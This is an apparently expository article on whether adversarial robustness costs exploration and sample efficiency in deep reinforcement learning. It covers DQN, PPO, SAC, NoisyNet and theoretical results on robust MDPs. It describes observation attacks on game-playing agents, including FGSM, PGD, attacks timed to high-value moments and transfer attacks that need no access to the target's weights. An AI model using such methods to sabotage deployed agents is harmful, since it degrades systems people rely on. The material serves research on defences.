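# Does adversarial robustness cost exploration and sample efficiency in deep reinforcement learning?

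## How agents learn, how they are attacked, and where noise enters

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the correct ones. The decision-making program, called the agent, acts and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the network so that later actions earn more reward. Researchers have trained agents to play video games and Go, walk in simulation and steer vehicles.

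The resulting networks are fragile. In 2017, two research groups independently showed that changes to the input image too small for a person to notice could make a competent game-playing agent lose. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep performing under such changes, and most methods for achieving it add noise, or deliberately harmful perturbations, during training or use. But learning already depends on noise, because an agent has to try actions that don't look best to find out how good they are. A defence may therefore interfere with learning. Whether it does, and how much, depends on details that the general term "noise" often leaves out.

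### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each time step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, the environment gives a reward r, and a new state s′ follows with a probability that depends only on s and a. A policy maps each state to either a single action or a set of probabilities over actions. The return is the total reward from one episode, such as one game, or one run that ends when a simulated robot falls over. Most algorithms maximise a discounted return, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, with γ a little below 1.

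Two functions summarise how good a situation is. V(s) is the expected discounted return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return after taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, Q obeys the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

If an action earns 1 now and leads to a state whose best action is worth 10, then with γ = 0.9 the action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. An algorithm can start from arbitrary guesses and apply the equation repeatedly as an update rule.

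*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, distinguishes the true state from the observation the agent receives. For example, an agent playing a video game receives the screen, not the console's memory. An attacker who alters the observation can change where a ball appears on the screen without changing its position in the game. Theorists formalise this situation as the state-adversarial MDP.

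### DQN, PPO and SAC

DQN, the deep Q-network, is the oldest of the algorithms that recur in this literature. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network that takes the last four frames of a game and outputs one Q-value per action. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Training moves each Q-value towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Since that target also comes from a network, DQN computes it with an older, frozen copy of the weights, called the target network, so that the target does not shift at every update. DQN also stores recent experience (the last million frames, in 2013) in a replay memory and trains on random batches drawn from it. Each step of experience is then used in many updates, the random draw breaks up the correlation between neighbouring frames, and the data average over many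 past behaviours instead of following only the latest one. Disabling replay caused a severe drop in performance, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*. Learning from old data is called off-policy learning, because the behaviour policy, which collected the experience, differs from the policy that the network is learning.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of steps, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and makes the better actions more probable. It reuses each batch for several updates, which risks changing the policy so much that it stops working. PPO therefore clips the objective. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one passes a limit, typically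 0.8 or 1.2, in the direction that raises the objective, moving it further doesn't raise the objective any more. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the clipped version averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. PPO is on-policy, meaning that it needs fresh data for each round of updates and discards the old data.

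SAC (soft actor-critic) keeps a replay memory and trains a policy network alongside a Q-network. Its distinctive objective, as given in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), is to maximise reward plus α times the policy's entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over actions, and α, the temperature, sets how much that spread counts. The paper names on-policy learning as one cause of poor sample efficiency in PPO and related methods, and reports that SAC learned from fewer samples. An earlier paper on the algorithm, *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), suggests that entropy maximisation is also a promising route to robustness. However, robustness in this line of work mostly means tolerance of errors in a model or an estimate, which is an easier test than an adversary who searches for the worst error.

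### Why agents need noise

Suppose an agent has opened door A and received a reward of 1. It has never opened door B, which it values at 0 but which would give a reward of 10. If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, it will never open door B. More training on the same data will not help, because the data contain nothing about door B.

Epsilon-greedy exploration is the simplest remedy. The agent takes a random action with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Mnih and colleagues lowered epsilon from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and held it there. When actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, Gaussian noise serves the same purpose. In PPO, the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian from which the agent samples its action. In SAC, the network also sets the spread, so the amount of noise can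 vary from state to state. Algorithms with deterministic policies, such as DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), add noise to the actions the policy chooses. Parameter noise perturbs the network's weights instead of its actions.

None of this noise steers the agent toward reward. If the first reward lies behind twenty specific actions that the agent does not yet favour, epsilon-greedy with epsilon at 0.1 finds it with a probability below 0.1²⁰. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye are roughly this sort of game. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) gets round the difficulty in both by starting training episodes from points that human players had reached. A defence that slightly weakens exploration could have no noticeable effect in an easy game but severely harm learning in one of these.

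### Atari and MuJoCo

Most of the numbers come from two families of tasks. One is the Atari benchmark, a set of games for the Atari 2600 console, run in an emulator. The standard preparation turns each screen into an 84 × 84 greyscale image and stacks four of them, giving 28,224 input numbers. The return is the game score, which ranges from −21 to 21 in Pong but runs into the thousands in other games. Averages of raw scores across games therefore mean little, so many papers use a normalised score, 100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play), where 0 is random play and 100 is a human tester. Mnih and colleagues clipped every reward to −1, 0 or 1 during training, so their agent was not learning to maximise exactly the game score they reported.

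MuJoCo is a physics engine, and the MuJoCo benchmark is a set of simulated bodies to control, including Hopper (one leg), Walker2d (two legs) and HalfCheetah. The agent observes a short list of positions and velocities, 11 numbers for Hopper. Reward in these locomotion tasks comes mostly from moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort, and Hopper and Walker2d add a bonus for each timestep the body stays upright. A Hopper return around 1,000 may therefore come from an agent that has learned to stand still without falling. MuJoCo scores have no human baseline and are meaningful only in comparison with other agents' scores on the same version of the same task.

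### Attacks on observations

An attacker with no limits could replace the screen with a blank one, so research on attacks sets a perturbation budget b, the largest change the attacker may make to one observation. Usually b limits the change to each input number separately (the ℓ∞ norm). Some studies instead limit the total change, which permits very different attacks. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, found that under a limit on total change, the best attack on a Pong agent was to paint in a fake ball. A value of b therefore means little without the norm and the scale of the inputs.

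Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. The attacker defines a loss that rises as the agent's preferred action becomes less likely, computes the gradient of that loss with respect to each input, and moves every input by exactly b in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + b · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

One step is enough when the network is close to linear near x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does not rely on that. It takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves any input that is more than b from its original value back to that limit. PGD takes more computation and usually finds more damaging perturbations. Robust return, the return under attack, is therefore more informative when the attack is stronger, and a good score against FGSM alone may just mean that the one-step approximation failed.

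A made-up example shows how an attacker can change an agent's action by shifting each input by only a hundredth of its range. Suppose an observation has 100 numbers between 0 and 1, and the gap Q(up) − Q(down) is a weighted sum of them in which every weight is either +1 or −1. The gap is 0.5, so the agent moves up. With a budget b of 0.01, the attacker lowers each input that has weight +1 by 0.01 and raises each input that has weight −1 by 0.01. Each change reduces the gap by 0.01, so the 100 changes together reduce it by 1. The gap is now −0.5, and the agent moves down.

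Suppose instead that a coin toss decides the direction of each change, while the size stays at 0.01. The changes mostly cancel, and their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 × √100 = 0.1. A flip requires a sum more than five standard deviations from zero, which happens in fewer than one draw in a million. With n inputs of equal weight, the attacker's effect grows with n and the effect of random changes grows with √n, so the ratio between them is √n. This is √28,224 = 168 for an Atari input and about 3 for Hopper. Real networks are not linear and their weights are not equal, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that random noise approximates an attacker much less well on images than on short lists of joint angles.

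Experiments on images are consistent with the direction of this argument. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared random noise with FGSM on an agent that played Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel did little harm and noise of 0.05 did a great deal, whereas FGSM succeeded at far lower levels (they tested 0.001 and 0.005). This was one game and one algorithm, and their noise only raised pixel values, so it also brightened the picture. Huang and colleagues tested four games and three algorithms and found that FGSM with b = 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image, often cut the return by half or more. Rounding would remove such a small perturbation if the picture were saved as an 8-bit file, so the attacker has to change the pixel values after that stage.

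The budget limits the size of each change, but not how often the attacker makes one. Kos and Song perturbed about 120 frames per episode, choosing moments when the agent's value estimate was high, and did much more damage than when they perturbed 125 evenly spaced frames. An attacker also does not need the agent's weights. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on a separately trained network and used them against the target. This made the attack weaker, but it still lowered the return significantly in most games.

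### Sorting the noise

"Training with noise" can describe procedures that have almost nothing in common. They can differ in what the noise alters, whether it is random or adversarial, and when it is applied.

Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by whether they target the state, action, model or reward. The components that matter most for the trade-off here are the observation, the action, the network's weights and the environment's dynamics. Perturbing the dynamics changes the environment's actual state, as when someone shoves a robot and it moves. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, study changes to the environment's state and report that existing robust algorithms may not suit them, so protecting one component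 may not protect another.

| Procedure | What it touches | Random or adversarial | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, Gaussian action noise | action | random | data collection |
| Parameter noise | weights | random | data collection, in some versions also the learning update |
| Adversarial training on perturbed observations | observation | adversarial | data collection and learning update |
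| Robust regularisation (a loss term that penalises decisions which change within b) | observation | adversarial | learning update |
| Randomised smoothing (a decision pooled over many noised copies of the input) | observation | random | test time, sometimes also training |
| FGSM or PGD attack on a finished agent | observation | adversarial | test time |
| Shoves, altered friction or mass | dynamics | either | data collection or test time |

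The kind of harm noise can do depends mostly on when it enters. Noise during data collection changes which situations the agent encounters. Noise added only during the learning update doesn't change the current batch of experience, but it changes the next policy and therefore the data collected afterward. Noise added only at test time, to a normally trained agent, can lower the return but can't affect learning or the number of training samples used.

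Similar noise can also affect what an agent learns in different ways. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes two formulations by Tessler and colleagues, in which the agent takes either a polluted action with a fixed probability or a blend of its own action and the polluted one. The fixed-probability version is epsilon-greedy with the random action replaced by an adversary's. DQN's learning target assumes that the agent will act greedily from the next step on, so epsilon-greedy's random actions add variety to the data without making the learned policy more cautious. But an agent trained to do well despite polluted actions has to allow for them, and may stay further from the cliff edge even when there is no adversary.

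### Three costs and how to measure them

First, a defence may lower clean return, which is the return when nothing perturbs the agent at test time. In principle, this is simple to measure by averaging the return over many unperturbed episodes and several independent training runs, then comparing the result with that of the same algorithm trained without the defence.

Sample efficiency is a separate matter. It concerns how many environment steps an agent needs to reach a given return, and a table of final scores does not contain it. Consider two invented agents, one plain and one with a defence:

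| Environment steps | Clean return, plain agent | Clean return, defended agent |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 300 |
| 400,000 | 2,800 | 700 |
| 600,000 | 3,000 | 1,400 |
| 800,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

A paper that reported only the last row would show no loss from the defence. But the defended agent took four times as many steps to reach a return of 2,000, and its average return over the five checkpoints is 1,480, compared with 2,760 for the undefended agent. If training had stopped at 400,000 steps, the defence would have seemed to cut the return by three quarters, when it only slowed learning. Steps to a threshold and average return over training both measure this slowdown.

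Algorithms can rank differently depending on whether reward is averaged over all of training or only over the final episodes. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms, including ACER, on 49 Atari games. PPO scored highest on 30 games and ACER on 18 when reward was averaged over all of training. When it was averaged over the last 100 episodes, ACER scored highest on 28 and PPO on 19.

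Exploration is the hardest to measure. Direct measures count the distinct states an agent visits, or test whether it ever finds the reward in a game like Montezuma's Revenge. Policy entropy is easier to compute but less reliable, because an agent can act very randomly and still never leave the first room. Entropy can even be misleading with SAC, because the version by Haarnoja and colleagues adjusts the temperature to hold average entropy at a preset target. A defence could therefore narrow the range of states visited while barely changing the entropy. Return is not a good substitute either. Poor exploration may make an agent learn slowly or settle permanently on a mediocre policy, but so may conflicting terms in its loss function, and the learning curve alone is not enough to tell which is the cause.

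## What proofs say about the cost in return, samples and exploration

A learning curve combines the effects of robustness on return, sample efficiency and exploration, but a proof can separate them by assuming some of them away. If the agent has unlimited data, any return it still loses is due to robustness itself. If it can query a simulator at any state, the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on exploration. Most of these proofs concern small, idealised problems without neural networks. They can show that a tradeoff is unavoidable in some problem, or absent from a whole class of problems, but not how large it is for a DQN agent playing Pong.

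### Return: the state-adversarial MDP

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial MDP. It extends an ordinary MDP by giving each state s a set of observations ŝ that the adversary may show the agent in place of s. With a perturbation budget b, this set contains everything within b of s. The agent picks its action from π(a | ŝ), but the reward and the next state still depend on the true s. The adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, which fits FGSM and PGD attacks on a network whose weights no longer change.

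For a fixed policy, finding the worst attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem seen from the other side. The attacker's actions are the observations it can show, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. A strongest attacker therefore always exists, and the agent's value against it obeys a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

V(s) = min over allowed ŝ of the expected value of [ r + γ · V(s′) ], with the action drawn from π(a | ŝ)

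Choosing a good policy is harder. An invented example has one-step episodes and two equally likely states, A and B. Each state has its own right action, which gives a reward of 10 in that state and 0 in the other. A safe action gives a reward of 6 in both. The adversary can make either state look like the other.

| Policy | Clean return in A | Clean return in B | Robust return in A | Robust return in B |
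|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the action that looks right | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always take the safe action | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always take A's action | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between A's action and B's | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The policy in the top row, usually called the nominal policy, is best when there is no attack. The safe policy gives up 4 points of clean return for 6 points of robust return. More data or a better network would not recover the 4 points, because under attack the observation no longer identifies the state. An agent can also mix the two, following the nominal policy with probability q and the safe policy otherwise. Its clean return is then 6 + 4q and its robust return 6 − 6q, so each extra point of clean return lowers robust return by 1.5 points. The better choice depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction f of episodes are attacked, the nominal policy averages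 10(1 − f), which is better than the safe policy's 6 until f reaches 40%.

Zhang and colleagues call a policy optimal if it does at least as well as any other from every state when each policy faces its own strongest adversary. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy, but they prove that a state-adversarial MDP may not. In the table's example, always taking A's action earns 10 in A whatever the adversary does, and always taking B's action earns 10 in B, but no policy can do both. They also prove that the best deterministic policy may do worse than a randomized one. If the safe action earned 4 instead of 6, choosing between A's and B's actions by coin toss would guarantee an average of 5 in both states, which no deterministic policy could match.

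The non-existence result comes from requiring one policy to have the best value at every state at once. An engineer can instead fix how often each starting state occurs and look for the policy with the highest average robust return. This problem is well posed, and it has a solution when there are finitely many states and actions. In the table, the solution is the safe policy.

Zhang and colleagues' own counterexample has three states, no time limit and a discount factor γ of 0.99. Staying put earns 1 in two of the states, and moving on earns 1 in the third. The adversary can disguise any state as any other. The nominal policy is worth 100 from every state without an attack and 0 with one, while acting at random is worth 50 either way. Always staying is worth 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. In both this example and the two-state one, the adversary can remove all information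 from the observation, which a small pixel budget doesn't allow. The examples therefore prove that robustness can lower return, but they don't show how much it usually does.

Zhang and colleagues also bound how much an attack can hurt a given policy:

clean value − robust value ≤ C × the largest change in action probabilities that the attacker can cause at any state

The change is the total variation distance, the amount of probability one has to move to turn one distribution into the other. C is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. This inequality motivated the SA regulariser, a form of robust regularisation that penalises such changes during training. The bound is very loose. With γ at 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is 19,802, although no attack can lower the return by more than 100, so the bound is informative only when the largest change is below about half a percentage point.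 It also compares a policy's return under attack only with the same policy's clean return. The safe policy never changes its action and so loses nothing under attack, but the inequality leaves out the 4 points of clean return given up by choosing it.

### When the ordinary optimal policy is already robust

The two-state example works because A and B need different actions and the adversary can make the agent confuse them. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study what follows if the adversary can never make the agent confuse states that need different actions. In each state s, the adversary may show the agent only those observations within the budget that have the same optimal action as s under Q*, the Q-function of the best possible policy. This restriction replaces a consistency assumption used in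 an earlier version of the work, presented at ICML 2024.

Under the restriction, the policy that maximises clean return also maximises robust return, from every state. That policy takes the same action whatever the adversary shows it, so its robust return equals its clean return. Any other policy has an equal or lower clean return, which an attack can only reduce. Robustness therefore requires no loss of clean return, and the conflict in the table disappears.

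The theorem is correct, but it holds trivially in the two-state example. The only observation that shares A's optimal action is A itself, so the restricted adversary has no other observation to substitute. The theorem's practical value depends on how often a real observation has a neighbour with a different optimal action.

Li and colleagues argue that this is rare. They prove that any such state must lie within b of either a tie, where two actions are equally good, or a jump in Q* at which the best action changes. They estimate the volume of these exceptional states at roughly b^d, where d is the number of inputs. That estimate fits ties at isolated points, but ties normally form a surface, like a line dividing a square in two, because they are the solutions of a single equation in d unknowns, Q*(s, a₁) = Q*(s, a₂). The volume near a surface grows in proportion to b, not b^d. Suppose there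 are 11 inputs, as in Hopper, each running from 0 to 1, and b is 0.05. The states within b of a flat boundary halfway along one input then fill a tenth of the space, while those within b of a single interior point fill 0.1¹¹ of it, or one part in a hundred billion.

Still, a wide band of exceptional states may do little harm. If Q* is smooth, two actions that tie at the boundary are worth nearly the same just beside it, so an agent tricked into the wrong one loses little. States are dangerous where Q* jumps or changes steeply, as it does at the edge of a cliff. Even a small volume of these states can matter, since an attacker needs only a few of them on the agent's path. Kos and Song's attack on Pong did the most damage when they chose when to attack.

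The premise looks quite plausible in Atari at small budgets. Moving a bright ball by one pixel changes some input values by a large part of their range, whereas a budget of 1/255 lets each value change by only one grey level. Such a perturbation can't turn one genuine screen into another with the ball somewhere else, and a person would choose the same move for the original and perturbed screens. The argument is weaker for large budgets and faint objects.

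For simulated robots, however, a slightly altered list of positions and velocities often describes another state that the robot could really be in. The best torque normally varies with position, so the optimal actions of two neighbouring states rarely match exactly. The proof also assumes a finite number of actions, which excludes continuous torques. Li and colleagues point out that physical laws tend to make Q* continuous in control tasks, which supports the weaker claim that a small perturbation should reduce the nominal policy's return only slightly. Even this claim is doubtful when a foot is about to strike the ground or a fall is about to end the episode.

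Li and colleagues argue that ordinary agents fail under tiny perturbations, even though the optimal policy is so often robust, because trained agents are close to optimal only on average. For example, a Q-function with a single input between 0 and 1 might pick the wrong action in 50 slivers, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.02 apart. The agent would err in 0.5% of states, which would barely affect its clean return. But every state lies within about 0.01 of a sliver, so an attacker with b = 0.01 could always reach one. Li and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is possible however small the average error is. In the problem they construct, the share of vulnerable states drops to about 2b when the largest error is small. They therefore train agents such as CAR-DQN on an approximation of the largest error instead of the average error that DQN minimises.

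Keeping the largest error small requires good data, because a single badly learned state can make it large. The corresponding theorem for sampled experience requires the probability of visiting each state-action pair to stay above some positive number. Li and colleagues remark that epsilon-greedy exploration meets this condition, since it gives every pair a positive chance of being visited. But in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, that chance can be tiny. So even where the optimal policy loses no return by being robust, learning it may take a great deal of experience.

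### Samples: robustness to changed dynamics

The sharpest results on the amount of data concern changes to the environment's dynamics rather than to the agent's observations. In a distributionally robust MDP, the agent always sees the true state, but an adversary picks the transition probabilities at test time. It picks them from an uncertainty set, which contains all distributions within some distance σ of the training ones. This model can represent a slippery floor, but not a doctored screen.

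Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many samples a learner needs in this setting. They assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses, so exploration plays no part. Let N be the number of states times the number of actions, and let Δ be how far the learned policy's value may fall short of the best. For the robust problem, both values are worst cases over the uncertainty set. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the learner needs the following numbers of samples.

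| Problem | Samples needed | Compared with an ordinary MDP, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | N / [(1 − γ)³ Δ²] | 1 |
| Robust, total variation distance | N / [(1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · Δ²] | 1/10 at σ = 0.1 |
| Robust, χ² divergence, σ around 1 | N / [(1 − γ)⁴ Δ²] | 100 |

With total variation, robust learning is never harder than ordinary learning, and it gets easier as the uncertainty set grows. This is because the adversary can move a share σ of the probability to the worst state at every step, whatever the agent does, which makes distant consequences matter less. In an ordinary MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, the values of two states can differ by up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. In the robust problem with σ = 0.1, they can differ by only about 10, and quantities that vary less take fewer samples to estimate.

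That saving depends on measuring accuracy in absolute terms. If Δ must instead be 1% of the possible spread in values, then Δ is 1 in the ordinary problem and about 0.1 in the robust one. The same formulas then give 10⁶ × N samples for ordinary learning and 10⁷ × N for robust learning, so robust learning needs ten times as many samples instead of a tenth as many. The formulas don't give the number of samples needed to reach a given clean return in either case.

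The χ² divergence is the average squared relative change in the outcomes' probabilities, weighted by their training probabilities. Limiting this divergence still allows very large relative changes to rare events. An adversary with σ = 1 can add up to √(p(1 − p)) to the probability of an outcome that has probability p in training. It can raise a probability of 1% to about 11%, and one of 0.01% to about 1%, a hundredfold increase. Because the adversary can make rare events so much more likely, the learner needs accurate estimates of them, which gives some intuition for why it needs extra samples.

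Shi and colleagues' upper and lower bounds for χ² match only when σ is around 1. Their general upper bound is N(1 + σ)/[(1 − γ)⁴Δ²]. At γ = 0.99, their lower bound exceeds the ordinary sample requirement when σ is between roughly 0.01 and 5, or above about a million. For σ between about 5 and a million, the two bounds don't establish whether robust learning is harder.

None of this applies directly to attacks on observations. An observation attack changes where the agent ends up by changing its actions, so the possible changes depend on the policy. An attacker has no influence over an agent that always takes the safe action. In Shi and colleagues' model, the uncertainty set is the same for every policy, which is part of why the calculation is tractable.

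### Exploration: states the agent never meets in training

A deep reinforcement learning agent usually has no generative model, so it has to start each episode at the beginning and learn from wherever its actions lead. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, again took changed dynamics as the threat and showed that a robust policy is not, in general, learnable this way.

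Their counterexample has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives none. Every episode starts in the good state and lasts three steps. In training, the good state always leads back to itself. In the bad state, one of two actions is more likely to lead back to the good state, and the two versions of the problem differ in which action that is. At test time, the adversary moves the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability σ. The agent then needs to know which action is better, but it can't have learned this in training because it never reached the bad state.

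Suppose, for illustration, that σ is 0.1 and that in training the better action leads out of the bad state with probability 0.9 and the worse one with probability 0.2. The wrong choice then lowers worst-case return by 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.07 per episode. A learner that can only guess loses at least 0.035 per episode on average in one of the two versions, and this loss is no smaller after a million episodes than after one. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that the total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of episodes, whatever the algorithm. No exploration bonus or noise schedule helps, because no sequence of actions reaches the bad state in training, but a simulator that can start the agent there solves the problem.

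A bad state that is merely rare causes similar trouble. Suppose an agent reaches it in 0.1% of training episodes. The probability of missing it in n episodes is 0.999ⁿ, so the agent needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of visiting it even once. A hundred visits, a modest number for comparing two actions, would take about 100,000 episodes. In Lu and colleagues' variant, the probability of reaching the bad state in an episode is 2 to the power of minus the episode length. With 20-step episodes, a 95% chance of at least one visit takes about three million episodes.

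An agent trained only for clean return loses little by ignoring such a state. If playing badly there loses 10 points, the average loss is 0.01 points per training episode. An adversary that makes the state a hundred times more common raises that average to 1 point. An agent therefore needs to explore more to be robust, even if the defence doesn't reduce how much it explores.

Lu and colleagues also identify a case in which the difficulty vanishes. They assume that some state has a worst-case value of zero under the best robust policy. A state of permanent failure, from which the agent can never earn anything again, is enough. The worst thing a total-variation adversary can do is send the agent there, and the agent needs no training for a state in which every action is worthless. In the counterexample, by contrast, the agent could recover from the bad state, so it mattered what it did there.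 With H steps per episode, their algorithm needs on the order of

min(H, 1/σ) · H² · N / Δ²

episodes. At σ = 0 this equals the best possible rate for ordinary learning, apart from logarithms, and it falls as σ grows. The guarantee depends on a particular form of exploration, in which the algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. Epsilon-greedy agents do not inherit it. Tasks in which a fall or a lost life ends the episode come close to meeting the assumption. Tasks in which the agent can stumble and recover need another zero-value state to satisfy it.

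A 2022 paper by Dong and colleagues claimed an efficient algorithm for the case where every state has some chance of following every other in training, but Lu and colleagues report that its proof misuses a lemma. In the July 2026 revision of their own paper, Lu and colleagues list several follow-up papers. In 2025, papers by He and colleagues and by Ghosh and colleagues treated uncertainty sets of other shapes, and a second paper by Ghosh and colleagues replaced the table of states with general function approximation, which includes neural networks. Papers by Zheng and Lin and by Farhat and colleagues, also in 2025, extended the problem to several competing agents.

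The strict impossibility doesn't apply to attacks on observations. An attacker who alters only what the agent observes doesn't change the dynamics, so the agent can reach any state the attacker could steer it into by taking the same wrong actions in training. But a competent agent may take those actions very rarely, so reaching those states may require many samples. This suggests that an adversary during training could help exploration by pushing the agent into situations it would otherwise avoid.

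### Entropy: an exploration device that also protects

So far exploration has appeared as something robustness requires. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove that an objective that encourages exploration can also provide robustness. They show that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which like SAC maximizes reward plus α times entropy, protects against some changes to the rewards and the dynamics.

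When the adversary changes rewards, it may lower the reward for some actions, but its budget limits how far it can do so without raising others. With two actions, and the smallest budget that allows the adversary to leave the rewards unchanged, the condition is e^c₁ + e^c₂ ≤ 2, where c₁ and c₂ are the cuts to the two rewards. Suppose both actions have a reward of 1. To cut the first reward by 0.5, the adversary has to raise the second by at least 1.05. An agent that always takes the first action then gets 0.5, whereas one that chooses by tossing a coin gets about 1.27 on average. No permitted change can push the second agent's average below 1. Random behaviour helps because the adversary does most damage by cutting the rewards of actions it can predict the agent will take.

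*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) had already linked maximum-entropy learning to adversarially chosen rewards. It proves that, for any collection of possible reward functions, there is a single reward function for which maximum-entropy learning produces the best worst-case policy. The proof defines this reward as the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so one must solve the robust problem before writing the reward down.

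Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem covers changed dynamics, and its conditions are demanding. The reward must always be positive, and the next state must have finite entropy. The agent must also train on a pessimistic substitute for the reward it cares about:

substitute reward = (1/T) · log(reward) + entropy of the next state

Here T is the length of an episode. Maximising this substitute plus the policy's entropy maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of altered dynamics. This set grows with the policy's entropy, and Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness appears only when α is fairly large.

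Each condition excludes something common in practice. Pong has negative rewards. In a deterministic simulator with continuous states, the entropy of the next state is minus infinity, so the theorem doesn't apply as it stands. An ordinary SAC run trains on the original reward, but any guarantee it gets is for a different reward function. Researchers often evaluate SAC by having the trained agent take only its most likely action, which removes the randomness the proof depends on. A lower bound can also be far below the true value, so maximising it may not produce the most robust policy available.

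The theorem also doesn't cover attacks on observations, and the two-state problem shows why entropy is a poor substitute there. In a one-step problem, the maximum-entropy policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(reward/α). At α = 1, the agent earns about 9.9 without an attack and 0.1 with one, almost the same as the nominal policy. At α = 10, it earns 6.9 and 3.8. A mix of the nominal and safe policies with the same clean return of 6.9 would have a robust return of 4.7. The entropy term does worse because it rewards all randomness, including choosing an action that looks worthless, while only one particular action is a useful precaution in this problem. As α grows without limit, the agent takes each of the three actions a third of the time and earns 5.3 with or without an attack, less than the 6 it would get by always playing safe.

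## Experiments that test exploration noise as a defence

Maximum-entropy learning uses the same randomness to explore and to resist an adversary, but its robustness proofs don't cover attacks on observations. Researchers have tested another kind of exploration noise, parameter noise, against such attacks. Groups at DeepMind and OpenAI proposed it for exploration in 2017, and it often raises return when there is no attack. If it also made agents harder to fool, a designer could get both robustness and faster learning from it.

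### How NoisyNet works

Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, developed NoisyNet, in which every weight in the network's final, fully connected layers has the form

weight = μ + σ · z

Training learns the mean μ and the scale σ, while z is a random number with mean zero. The agent draws a z for every weight, computes its Q-values with the resulting network and takes the action with the highest Q-value, without using epsilon-greedy. It draws again after each learning step. Their DQN takes one learning step per action, so the agent acts with slightly different weights at every time step.

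The learning update is also noisy. The algorithm computes the loss with one noise sample for the network and another for the target network, then updates both μ and σ by gradient descent. Training can therefore increase the noise on some weights and reduce it on others.

A small made-up layer shows how this produces exploration. It takes the inputs 1 and 2 and outputs Q(left) and Q(right). Every weight has a σ of 0.1. In the second row, z is −1 and −0.5 for the two weights of Q(left), and 0.5 for both weights of Q(right).

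| Weights used | Q(left) | Q(right) | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means only | 1.0 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.0 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.8 | left |
| One noisy draw | 0.9 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.65 × 1 + 0.65 × 2 = 1.95 | right |

If the z's are independent standard Gaussians, the noise in the gap between the two Q-values has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32. The mean gap is 0.2, so about 26% of draws reverse the order. With a mean gap of 1, fewer than one draw in a thousand would reverse it. Epsilon-greedy takes random actions equally often in both cases. NoisyNet therefore avoids most actions with very low estimated values, but it may also miss a good action whose value it has badly underestimated.

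Drawing a separate z for every weight is slow, so the DQN version draws one random number per input and one per output and combines them. A layer with 512 inputs and 18 outputs then needs 530 random numbers instead of 9,234. The noise starts out comparable in size to the weights and doesn't necessarily shrink during training. Fortunato and colleagues tracked the average σ in five Atari games. It fell in the last layer in all five games but rose in the second-to-last layer in three. A fully trained NoisyNet agent may therefore still act randomly when someone attacks it.

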